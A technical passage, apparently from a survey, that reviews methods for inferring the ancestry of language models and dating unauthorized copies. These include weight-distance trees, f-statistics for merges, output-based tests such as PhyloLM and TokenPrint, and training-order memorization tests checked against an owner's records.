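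These errors matter most when an investigator uses a clock to set the latest date a company could have copied a model. Averaging makes that date too late, which favours the company. Multiplying a change by 1.5 makes it too early, which counts against the company. Twenty days of training would look like 45, so the date would be off by 25 days and might fall before the owner had published the weights.

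### Why no tree fits

Take $s = 1$. The squared distance from the ancestor to each of $a$ and $b$ is 1, the squared distance between $a$ and $b$ is 2, and the merge is at squared distance 0.5 from all three. The merge therefore looks like a checkpoint halfway from the ancestor to $a$, and also like one halfway from the ancestor to $b$. If a tree had it in both places, the squared distance between $a$ and $b$ would be 1 instead of 2. The four-point score $\delta$, which is 0 when distances fit a tree perfectly, is 1 for these four models, the worst possible value.

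Some species also have an ancestry that doesn't fit a tree well. Mitchell (2016), in *Distinguishing Convergence on Phylogenetic Networks*, lists hybridization, horizontal gene transfer and recombination among the processes that networks represent better than trees. Merging two whole models resembles hybridization, which is interbreeding between distinct groups. Copying a few layers from one model into another resembles horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA moves between organisms without reproduction, as often happens in bacteria.

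Recombination joins stretches of DNA from two parental copies, so each stretch comes from a single parent. In a model assembled from whole layers, each layer likewise comes from one parent, but in an averaged model every weight is a mixture of the parents' weights.

Recombination cuts inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces each generation, so recent mixing generally leaves longer stretches from a single source, as *Human genetic admixture* explains. *Ancient Admixture in Human History* (Patterson, Moorjani and colleagues, 2012) describes a method, rolloff, that uses the traces of this process to date the mixing. In the paper's simulations, it was quite accurate for dates up to 500 generations ago. Averaging models' weights leaves no such stretches, while assembling a model from other models' layers does, but further training changes those layers without shortening them. Neither kind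 of merge therefore provides a new clock to replace the one that merging disrupts.

A phylogenetic network can at least show the mixed ancestry. Each branch of a tree splits the models into two groups. No tree can contain both a split that separates $a$ and the merge from the rest and a split that separates $b$ and the merge from the rest. NeighborNet allows such conflicts. It arranges the models in a circle. Each way of cutting the circle in two gives a split, and NeighborNet assigns the splits lengths that together fit the measured distances as closely as possible. It draws two conflicting splits as a box instead of a single line.

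Suppose somebody trains the merge further, in a new direction, until it has moved by another 0.5 in squared distance. The network then fits all the distances exactly, with the ancestor and the merge at opposite corners of a square. But both are now at a squared distance of 1 from $a$ and from $b$, so the network can't show which is the ancestor and which is the merge. A box can also come from measurement error or from similar training data, so it isn't proof of merging.

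Ritch's comparison of NeighborNet with neighbor joining is a poor test of how well networks handle merges, because most of the models were official releases or ordinary fine-tunes.

### A test for mixed ancestry

Geneticists often detect admixture with $f$-statistics, which use the frequency of a DNA variant in each population. If 30% of the gene copies in a population have the variant, its frequency is 0.3. For populations A, B and C with frequencies $a$, $b$ and $c$, Patterson and colleagues define

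$$f_3(C; A, B) = \text{average of } (c-a)(c-b)$$

over many sites in the genome. If the three populations are related by a tree, this is the length of C's own branch, so it can't be negative. If C is a mixture of A and B, its frequencies tend to lie between theirs. One bracket is then positive and the other negative, and $f_3$ can fall below zero.

We can put weights in place of frequencies and add up the products instead of averaging them. For the average of two siblings, this gives

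$$(m-a)\cdot(m-b) = -\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{4} = -\frac{s}{2}$$

The same inner product is the numerator of the cosine score in Witness Overlap, the test that uses a third relative to find the direction of descent. Castelo, Oteo and Oteo-García (2026), in *Mixtum*, use the same cosine for human populations and convert it to an angle. The angle is 180° when two populations have just mixed, and any angle above 90° indicates admixture. If a model is a fresh average of two others, the angle at that model between the directions to its parents should also be 180°, whereas Witness Overlap relies on angles of roughly 45° and 90°.

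This test for merged models is only a derivation, and its error rates are unknown. Li and colleagues use the score to find parents, not to detect merges. The only check here computes $f_3$ from Ritch's distances as $\frac{1}{2}(d_{AC}^2 + d_{BC}^2 - d_{AB}^2)$, where $d_{AC}$ is the distance between A and C, and so on. For the average of Qwen3-1.7B and its base, this gives about $-0.020$, and the derivation predicts $-0.021$.

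Later changes can hide the signal. If further training moves the merge by a squared distance of $c$ in an unrelated direction, $f_3$ becomes $c - s/2$. If the merge and its parents all trained at the same rate, $f_3$ reaches zero once the merge has had half as much further training as each parent had. Castelo and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated population that was a 20/80 mixture. Its angle was 80°, which gives no sign of admixture. When they used other populations to filter out the later changes, the angle rose to 149°, or to 170° with ten times as many sites.

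The test also misses models assembled from whole layers. Ritch combined the embeddings and first 14 layers of Qwen3-1.7B with the last 14 layers of its base. The merged model was at a distance of 0.156 from one parent and 0.242 from the other. The squares of these distances sum to 0.083, close to the squared distance between the parents (0.082), so $f_3$ is about zero. Comparing the models layer by layer would reveal the merge, because each layer would match one parent exactly.

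False positives are a more serious problem. Patterson and colleagues prove that a truly negative $f_3$ means C has a mixed history, but the proof assumes that changes on separate branches are uncorrelated. Task arithmetic can break this assumption. Qwen3-1.7B lies almost exactly between its base and a model that Ritch made by multiplying Qwen3-1.7B's change from that base by 1.5. By the same formula, $f_3$ for Qwen3-1.7B is about $-0.040$, so the test would classify it as a merge of the other two, even though one of them was made from it. A negative value shows that a model lies between two others, which can happen without a merge.

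### Finding the parents

An investigator may suspect that a model called M is more than a fine-tune of B and also contains part of A. The four-population statistic is useful here:

$$f_4(M, B; A, P) = (m-b)\cdot(a-p)$$

If M is only a fine-tune of B, the difference between them should be unrelated to what A learned, so $f_4$ should be about zero. If M is the average of A and B, $f_4$ is $s/2$. Further training in an unrelated direction doesn't change this on average, so $f_4$ can detect a contribution from A after $f_3$ has stopped working. Dividing $f_4$ by $(a-b)\cdot(a-p)$, which equals $s$, gives A's share of the merge, one half. Training M on the same data as A could also make $f_4$ positive, so the investigator would need to know how large it gets for unmerged models trained on similar data.

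When both parents are available and nobody has trained the merge further, a more direct method is to solve for each parent's share. Castelo and colleagues write a mixed population as $x = \alpha a + (1-\alpha) b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parents, and find the share $\alpha$ that fits best over all sites. For models, each weight gives one such equation. If a single $\alpha$ reproduces billions of weights to within rounding error, chance is not a plausible explanation. TIES and DARE don't use the same share for every weight, so their merges wouldn't fit this well.

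For populations, the estimated share of ancestry can reveal a mistake in the proposed history. Castelo and colleagues estimated that an Afro-Caribbean population had about 11% British ancestry and the rest from a source resembling the Yoruba of West Africa. When they treated the Yoruba as the mixture, the fit was just as good but the British share was $-12\%$, which is impossible. For models, a share below 0 or above 1 doesn't rule out a proposed history, because merging can produce one. For example, multiplying the weight change from ancestor to child by 1.5 gives a model with a share of 1.5 from the child and $-0.5$ from the ancestor.

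Li and colleagues tested whether Witness Overlap can be used to detect that a merged model descends from the base model its parents share, but they did not try to identify the parents. With one witness, the method was right 95.7% to 97.0% of the time for TIES and for SLERP, which merges two models by moving along an arc between them instead of a straight line.

The choice of witness matters, because using one of the merged models would give the wrong answer. With $a$ as the witness, the angle at the ancestor between $a$ and the average of $a$ and $b$ is 45°, while the angle at the average between $a$ and the ancestor is 90°. The test would therefore label the average as the ancestor's parent.

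### Averaging skills or keeping them intact

Gilestro compares averaging models with blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued, as an objection to Darwin's theory, that blending would halve a rare, useful trait at every cross until it disappeared. Genes aren't diluted this way because a child inherits a gene whole or not at all. But in a plain average of $N$ models, a change that only one parent has shrinks to $1/N$ of its size.

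To measure how much performance merging loses, Gilestro trained LoRA adapters for three kinds of task on the same base model, then compared averaging them with keeping them separate and sending each question to the specialist for that task. On hard tasks with a 7B model, the average scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while the separate specialists together scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merged 7B models scored 0.87 and the best specialist scored 0.81. A merged model can therefore outperform all its parents without further training, so better performance is not evidence that time has passed.

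Repeated merging can do much more damage. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, adding one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged ended at 0.80, while those that averaged their weights with another lineage every generation ended at 0.27. Merging with their own ancestor from three generations earlier gave 0.66. Averaging a model equally with its ancestor also cuts the squared distance between them to a quarter, so a clock based on that distance would show less time since the ancestor after the merge than before it.

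In 39 pairs of specialists, Gilestro also found no detectable link between the distance separating their adapters and the accuracy lost by merging. How often the two models disagreed on the same questions predicted the loss better, with a rank correlation of 0.45. All the pairs shared a base model, so this isn't evidence about merging unrelated models. But within a family, a large distance between the proposed parents isn't enough to rule out a merge.

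## What can be inferred about a model that can only be queried?

A company that wants to hide its model's origins can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. An outsider then has to infer the model's ancestry from its answers or, at best, its token probabilities.

### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene often exists in several versions, called alleles, and populations differ in how common each allele is. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as that gene's alleles. If a model continues a prompt with "the" 80% of the time, the allele "the" has a frequency of 0.8 in that model.

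The similarity between two models comes from a formula by Masatoshi Nei:

$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a|g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_2(a|g)^2}}, \qquad d = -\ln S$$

Here $P_1(a|g)$ is the probability that model 1 continues prompt $g$ with token $a$. $S$ is the cosine similarity that investigators use to compare weights, applied to token probabilities.

In an example with one prompt and two possible tokens, model 1 gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then $S = (0.48 + 0.08)/\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.52} \approx 0.94$, and the distance $d$ is 0.06. A third model with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 has a similarity of $0.32/0.68 \approx 0.47$ to model 1, so its distance from model 1 is 0.75.

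If new alleles arise at a constant rate and populations stay the same size, the similarity between populations shrinks by the same fraction each generation. Because $d$ is based on the logarithm of that similarity, it grows in proportion to time and can serve as a clock. There is no good reason to expect the same of language models. In the late Pythia checkpoints that Kishino and colleagues studied, the distance between outputs grew far more slowly than the amount of training.

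Yax and colleagues made their prompts by cutting off lines of mathematical text or computer code after 20 to 100 characters. A prompt is useless for comparing models if they all continue it in the same way, or if it allows so many continuations that even close relatives rarely match. Models can split the same word into different tokens, so PhyloLM compares the first four characters of each continuation. "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model writes it as one token or two.

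The investigator estimates the probabilities by sampling each of 128 prompts 32 times, which takes 4,096 short queries per model. With too few samples, even an exact copy looks different from the original. If every prompt had ten equally likely continuations, two sets of 32 samples from the same model would contain them in different proportions, and $S$ would be about 0.78 instead of 1. The continuations of real prompts are more predictable, and Ritch measured a distance of only 0.044 between a model and its 8-bit copy.

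Yax and colleagues applied neighbor joining to the distances among 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They first tested the method on five Mistral-family fine-tunes whose history they knew. The maths prompts produced exactly the right tree, while the code prompts produced the right branching but put the root in the wrong place.

In the larger trees, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups. But OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model, which come from three organizations, were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that all three organizations had used versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the closed models were hard to compare with the open ones because a chat service adds its own text around the user's prompt, so two models that receive the same question may be continuing different texts.

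PhyloLM is better at finding broad groups than at finding parents. When at most 1% of unrelated pairs could be wrongly counted as related, PhyloLM found 66% of the 83 documented parent-child pairs in Ritch's set, and Spanner found 99%. With neighbor joining, PhyloLM recovered 20 of the 49 families and Spanner recovered 35.

### Comparing a suspect with control models

Model Provenance Testing, by Nikolić and colleagues, is a simpler test that matches first tokens. Its control models should perform similar tasks to the alleged parent but must not be ancestors of the suspect model.

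For each control, a statistical test checks whether the suspect matches the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches that control. Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400. The lead is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead this large would arise by chance only a few times in a million.

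The alleged parent has to beat every control, and the method uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 (0.005), the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion weights each. The task was to identify each derived model's parent among all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models (its recall).

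For models with under a billion weights, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because smaller leads become statistically significant as the number of prompts grows. If the models agree on about half the prompts, the alleged parent needs a lead of roughly 5 points over its closest rival with 500 prompts, but only 2 points with 3,000, which similar training data could easily produce.

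The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for their larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. If the suspect model specializes in code and none of the controls do, almost any other coding model will look like its parent.

Precision was close to 100% when the investigator started with one named candidate, but the false candidates in that experiment were random models. In a real dispute, the accuser names a model because it already resembles the suspect, so false matches would probably be more common.

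An investigator who has to pay for each query can use fewer queries by choosing the prompts more carefully. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the candidate and control models. Average agreement between base models fell from 33% to 6%, and 500 of these prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the p-values lose their usual guarantee because the prompts are no longer independent.

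### Finding the direction from fine-tuning data

PhyloLM and Model Provenance Testing can't show which of two models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes TRACE, which can do so with gray-box access. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants should inherit some of that increase.

For each fine-tuning task, TRACE measures how much the average log-probability per token changes from one model to another. A child should differ from its parent on only one task, the one its developer trained it on. The score for a possible parent and child is

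$$s = \text{largest gain} - \max(\text{second-largest gain},\ \text{size of the largest loss})$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths to make model M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make model T. Training on maths raises the log-probability of the maths examples by 0.5, and training on translation raises that of the translation examples by 0.4.

| Possible parent and child | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
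|---|---|---|---|
| M to T | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Base to T | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| T to M | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

M is the best candidate for T's parent, and the negative score in the last row shows that the reverse direction is wrong. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

In tests on 25 small trees of seven or nine models, TRACE identified the right parent 74.0% of the time with the training examples and 55.8% with held-out examples (new examples of the same tasks). Random guessing would be right about 13% to 17% of the time. Building the tree from mismatched tokens, with the base model given, identified the right parent 62.0% of the time with training examples and 50.7% with held-out ones.

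Accuracy fell most for trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B, to 23% with held-out examples. Guessing that every model is a child of the base would have scored 33%. Inherited gains seem to come more from memorized examples than from general skill. TRACE detected an ancestor's task in 92% of cases with the training examples, but in only 46% with held-out examples, about the same as tossing a coin.

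In these tests, the investigator also knew the base model and all the possible tasks, and had every intermediate model. An outsider rarely has all that. But a company that fine-tuned its own model has the training examples, and could check whether a rival's model assigns them unusually high probabilities. Private examples would be much better evidence than public ones, since the rival may have trained on the same dataset.

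### When shared data looks like shared ancestry

Ritch compared PhyloLM with the Spanner distance, and the results show how convergence can mislead an investigator who sees only outputs. The table gives the median distance for each kind of relationship. The two measures use different scales, so distances can be compared only within a column.

| Relationship | PhyloLM (outputs) | Spanner (weights) |
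|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and parent | 0.249 | 0.141 |
| Long further training on new data | 0.430 | 1.441 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 0.441 | 1.565 |
| Unrelated, same lab | 0.779 | 1.568 |
| Unrelated, different labs | 1.159 | 1.568 |
| Pruned to fewer neurons and coordinates | 2.843 | 1.056 |

Unrelated models from the same lab produce much more similar outputs than unrelated models from different labs, although the weights are equally far apart in both cases. Labs tend to reuse training data and methods, which probably explains most of the difference. An investigator who used only other labs' models to estimate how similar unrelated models' outputs are could therefore mistake two separately trained models from one lab for relatives.

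Outputs can also reveal a relationship that is barely detectable in the weights. The pruned and distilled models still answer much like their parents, even though Spanner can barely distinguish them from unrelated models. There are only two such pairs, though, and distillation alone may have restored the resemblance. Pruning that damages a model's answers hides the relationship instead. The three models in the last row are further from their parents in behaviour than unrelated models are from one another.

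Nikolić and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared base models. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium are different sizes of the same OpenAI model, so neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Yet their outputs agreed on 64% of random prompts, almost twice the average of 33%.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the responses of 32 open models to 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", to find out how much resemblance comes from data alone. For each prompt, it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. If two lists share 13 tokens, the score is $13/27 \approx 0.48$.

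That was also the average score for Pythia models of different sizes, which EleutherAI trained separately on identical data. Fine-tunes and their base models averaged only 0.39, and models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. This fits Kuditipudi and colleagues' finding about independent models with similar training data.

However, the comparison between 0.48 and 0.39 rests on only three pairs of each kind. DeepSeek had trained all three fine-tunes on the answers of its R1 reasoning model. More ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model much more similar to its base, as with the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.81 with its base. Correcting for tokens that tend to appear whatever the prompt also narrows the gap, to 0.35 against 0.33. Shared data can clearly make models as similar as some real descent does, but these numbers aren't enough to conclude that it usually makes them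 more similar.

The effect of shared data also appears across labs. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile, with other models trained on the Pile. The corrected score, based on the final outputs, was 0.43 for RWKV, which has a different kind of architecture, and 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organization and uses a different tokenizer. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

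This resemblance appears early and does not grow steadily. After 0.7% of training, the corrected score for two sizes of Pythia was already 0.25, although the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of factual prompts. The score peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% of training and fell to 0.34 by the end. A score of 0.34 could therefore come from models early in training or at the end of it.

TokenPrint is still useful for narrowing a search. For each of five of DeepSeek's R1-trained models, the true base was among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it was the closest only once. In two of the other four cases, the closest model was the chat version of the same base.

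### Can branch lengths show how fast models evolve?

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from TokenPrint's, compared whole answers instead of next tokens. The team gave the same 600 prompts to each of 305 models. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a random projection compressed all of a model's lists into 128 numbers, called the model's "DNA".

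A classifier trained on these numbers distinguished 83 documented pairs of related models from 83 random pairs with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM. But random pairs are easy to reject because they mostly come from different labs. When all the models used the same Qwen tokenizer, accuracy fell from about 93% to between 83% and 87%.

The classifier also labeled some pairs as related that have no recorded relationship on Hugging Face. One pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and another was Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, two models from different labs. Wu and colleagues suggest that many such "false positives" are real relationships missing from the records. Some of these pairs may be related in the loose sense that one lab made both models, but similar training data would explain the resemblance just as well.

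Wu and colleagues then used neighbor joining and midpoint rooting to build a family tree. They interpret longer branches as faster evolution and conclude that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama. But the tree contains no dates, so its branch lengths can't be converted into speeds. A long branch could equally mean that a lab spent longer between releases.

Midpoint rooting assumes equal rates of change, so it also hides the differences in rate that Wu and colleagues want to measure. If the two most distant models in a tree are 10 units apart, midpoint rooting puts the root 5 units from each, and they seem to have changed at the same speed. If the true root is 2 units from one and 8 from the other, the second has changed four times as much in the same time. The tree may not have a true root, since it joins models that different labs trained from separate random weights.

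The tree roughly follows the history of the field from 2023 to 2025. That is reasonable evidence that models' answers have changed in a consistent direction, but a newer model can answer differently from an older one without descending from it.

Even with dates and a reliable root, the branch lengths would measure changes in behaviour, which are a poor guide to the amount of training. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 10 maths examples, its DNA moved 0.69 from the original. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples moved it only 0.80. Some of the initial jump could be sampling noise, because the models' outputs are partly random. Comparing two runs of the unchanged model would show how much of the jump is noise.

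If the distance follows a power law between those two points, it grows roughly as the number of examples to the power of 0.02. An investigator who measured 0.76 instead of 0.80, an error of 5%, would estimate about 900 examples instead of 10,000.

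## Can the owner's training records show when a copy was taken?

Biologists need a fossil or other dated evidence to convert a genetic difference into a time. For AI models, the owner's training records can provide that evidence. A developer with good records knows which examples the model trained on at each step and the date of each step, and usually has a series of saved checkpoints. If an investigator can find the step at which a suspect model branched off, they can look up its date without knowing how fast the weights change.

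### The trace of the training order

Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to examples from late in their training, because each step partly overwrites the effects of earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which old writing still shows faintly under the new. A copied model inherits the pattern. To look for it, the owner takes a random sample of their own training examples and calculates

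$$\phi = \rho\big(\log P_B(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where $P_B(x_i)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to example $x_i$, $t_i$ is the step at which the original model trained on it, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which the neuron-matching test also uses.

Most developers shuffle their data before training. If the suspect model is independent of the owner's run, the probabilities it assigns to the owner's training text can't be related to that random order, and any other order would have been just as likely. Like shuffling neurons, shuffling the step numbers therefore gives an exact p-value, whatever the data contain. A rival model trained on the same text in a different order should show no correlation, so shared data can't produce a false match.

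The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With $n$ examples, the correlation for an unrelated model has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore only one standard deviation above zero with 10,000 examples, but ten with a million, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-23}$.

Much of the noise comes from the text itself, since a standard software licence is easier to predict than a poem regardless of when in training the model saw it. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probability from a reference model, which must be independent of the owner's training order. The choice of reference matters a lot. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, testing a Pythia model against its own training order gave a p-value of 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and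 about $10^{-19}$ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same text in another order.

According to *Position* (2026), work done after *Pythia* (2023) used better methods and confirmed that models memorize more of the data they see later. *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the models of the same name, had reported that training order had little influence on memorization, but it counted only passages that a model could reproduce word for word. Such a count misses small changes in probability.

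### How well the test finds copies

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models, including some made by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. They report p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions were fine-tunes of the smallest Pythia models they tested, which have 1.4 billion weights. Three of these four had p-values above $10^{-5}$ and had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, typically giving the correct token less than a quarter of the probability their parents gave it. A copier who escaped detection this way would also lose much of the model's ability. The highest p-values for OLMo derivatives were still below $10^{-4}$.

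The test also seems to have revealed an error in the documentation of a published model. EleutherAI trained some Pythia models on the standard data and others on a version with duplicate documents removed. The table shows p-values for three models of the same size.

| Model | Standard training order | Deduplicated training order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | $10^{-62}$ | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | $10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |
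| Pythia-2.8B-deduped, earlier version | 0.73 | $10^{-79}$ |

The model in the middle row was almost certainly trained on the standard data, despite its name. Researchers often use it to study how training works, so some have probably been matching it with the wrong records.

The test needs a lot of access to the suspect model. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each Pythia derivative and at least a million for each OLMo derivative. They estimated that testing 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. If a service returns only text, the owner can give the model the start of each passage and check whether the token it produces next matches the one in the passage. One answer for each of 3 million passages was enough for a p-value of 0.00016 on an OLMo model.

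Text that has already been published, such as a series of social media posts, is much harder to test. One method counts short phrases that the text shares with each batch of the owner's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. On text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million. A second method repeats the last part of the owner's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. For a 7B OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but the results varied widely. In tests on very small models, this method stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned the copy on about 1% as many documents as the owner had used.

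### Finding where the trace ends

A copy taken at step $t$ can't have inherited anything from data that the owner used after step $t$. The suspect model should therefore give slightly raised probabilities to examples used before step $t$, especially the most recent, and ordinary probabilities to later ones. The owner could estimate $t$ by looking for the point in the training records where the probabilities drop.

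In principle, the drop could be quite easy to locate. Suppose the correlation over the steps before the split is 0.01, the probabilities rise steadily over that period, and the model has completely forgotten the oldest examples. The drop is then about 0.035 times the standard deviation across examples. To detect it at four standard errors, the owner would need about 27,000 examples from each side of the split. Pythia models trained on 1,024 examples per step, so this is only about 26 steps' worth of data. If fine-tuning shrank the drop to a tenth of its size, the owner would need 100 times as many examples, or about 2,600 steps' worth on each side, which is still a small part of a 143,000-step run.

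Nobody appears to have tested this on a fine-tuned copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues did treat later Pythia checkpoints as copies of earlier ones. The order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after another 70,000 steps ($p \approx 10^{-66}$), so the signal can last. Because they used only examples from before the supposed split, their experiment doesn't show whether the signal stops there.

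The nearest evidence comes from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, who wanted to help outsiders check a developer's account of how it trained a model. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. For each checkpoint $W$ and training example $d$, they measured memorization as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

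where a lower loss means a better prediction. On average, memorization of each block of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then gradually faded. Checkpoints from before that point had not seen the block and showed no such jump. For an unmodified copy, the trace therefore does end where it should, at least to within 1,000 steps.

Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer who joins the records of two separate training runs and presents them as one. Memorization of earlier data cut off abruptly at the join. A split between an owner's model and a copy should produce a similar cutoff, although further training by the copier would make it less sharp.

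### When the trace ends too early

An example's effect on the finished model depends on the learning rate as well as on how recent the example is. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured how well finished models predicted each batch of their own training data. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta_i$ at step $i$, the share of that step's update in the final weights is

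$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The product is the fraction of an update that survives later weight decay. Updates from the last few steps of a run survive almost entirely, but they are very small if the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. In one of their experiments, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model was best at predicting data from before the drop, so someone who dated a copy of it by where the trace ends could choose a date much too early.

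The owner can largely avoid this error by drawing the same curve for each saved checkpoint and finding the checkpoint whose curve best matches the suspect's. The error should also be smaller for a checkpoint stolen in the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high. The date matters most for copies of unpublished checkpoints like these.

Further training by the copier can also erase part of the trace. One Pythia model had gone through its deduplicated data once and then part of the way through again in a new order. The company CarperAI took the final checkpoint and trained it for another 32,500 steps on the same dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a very strong trace of the first pass ($p \approx 10^{-129}$) but none of the second ($p = 0.58$). An investigator relying on this result would have dated the copy to the end of the first pass, tens of thousands of steps too early.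 The extra training may have repeated examples from the second pass in yet another order, but nobody has checked this explanation.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) show in *Fresh in memory* that repeating training data can change when a model appears to have learned it. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in succession, with made-up names for the people involved. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%. When they instead trained the model on one of the older sets again, that set looked like the most recent. They leave open whether activations also reveal the order of pretraining data.

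### Matching a suspect to saved checkpoints

An investigator who has the suspect's weights can compare them directly with the owner's checkpoints, and an unmodified copy will match one of them exactly. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports several such matches among official OLMo 2 releases. The released 1B Instruct model, for example, is identical to the checkpoint labelled step 2,000. But the 13B base model is identical to two checkpoints, one labelled step 223,000 of the first stage of training and the other step 4,000 of the second. At least one of those labels is presumably wrong and would misdate a copy.

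For a fine-tuned copy, the investigator looks for the closest checkpoint. Let $w_s$ be the owner's weights at step $s$, and suppose someone copied the model at step $t$ and then changed its weights by $u$. The squared distance from the copy to checkpoint $s$ is

$$\|w_t + u - w_s\|^2 = \|w_t - w_s\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,u\cdot(w_t - w_s)$$

The copier's training adds the same $\|u\|^2$ to the distance from every checkpoint. If $u$ is perpendicular to the owner's changes, the last term is zero and the closest checkpoint is the right one, however long the copier trained. Unlike with a molecular clock, the investigator doesn't need to know any rates. It also helps that a run's checkpoints are spaced in an orderly way, as Ritch found for Pythia-410M.

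The method can fail if the copier keeps training the model in the same direction as the owner. Suppose successive checkpoints are 1 unit apart and the copier has moved the weights by 10 units. If the copier's change is orthogonal to the owner's next change, the squared distance is 100 to the checkpoint that was copied and 101 to the next one. But if the cosine between the two changes is more than 0.05, the next checkpoint will be closer and the copy will look too recent. A long period of further training on similar data could plausibly cause this.

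Some weights may not have changed during fine-tuning. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that 81% of a model's embedding values were still identical to the original's after fine-tuning, compared with 6% to 7% of the values in three sampled layers. Many tokens in the vocabulary probably never appeared in the fine-tuning data. If those tokens' embeddings changed between checkpoints during the owner's training, an investigator could look for a checkpoint where they exactly match the copy's.

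Checkpoint matching is more precise when the owner has kept more checkpoints. *Pythia-6.9B*, the model's documentation page, lists 154, including one for every 1,000 steps. A lab that kept only the last few couldn't use this method to place an earlier split, but it could still try the training-order test if it had kept its training data in the order it was used.

Both methods find a step in the owner's training. The copy can't have been taken before the date of that step, but it could have been taken later, since a stored checkpoint doesn't change.

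### Checking the owner's records

An accuser could forge a training order by getting the suspect model's probabilities for a set of documents, sorting the documents from least to most probable, and presenting the result as their training records. The forged order would correlate perfectly with the model's probabilities. The p-value is exact only if the owner trained on the data in the order given and chose that order at random.

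Choi and colleagues propose a way to prevent this. The developer runs the training data through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short, unpredictable number, and uses that number to set the order of the data. Changing even one character would produce a different order, so nobody can choose the order they want. A verifier then uses the memorization test to check that the checkpoints fit the order, and retrains a few short stretches to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. Running the memorization tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Only retraining can detect extra data that the developer left out of the records.

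The proposal lets developers add a 32-bit number of their choice so that they can run the same data in different orders. A dishonest accuser could try all 4.3 billion values and keep the order that best fits the suspect model. By chance alone, the best fit would have a p-value of around $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A p-value of $10^{-8}$ is therefore weak evidence if the accuser might have searched this way, but the search would be extremely unlikely to produce one of $10^{-60}$.

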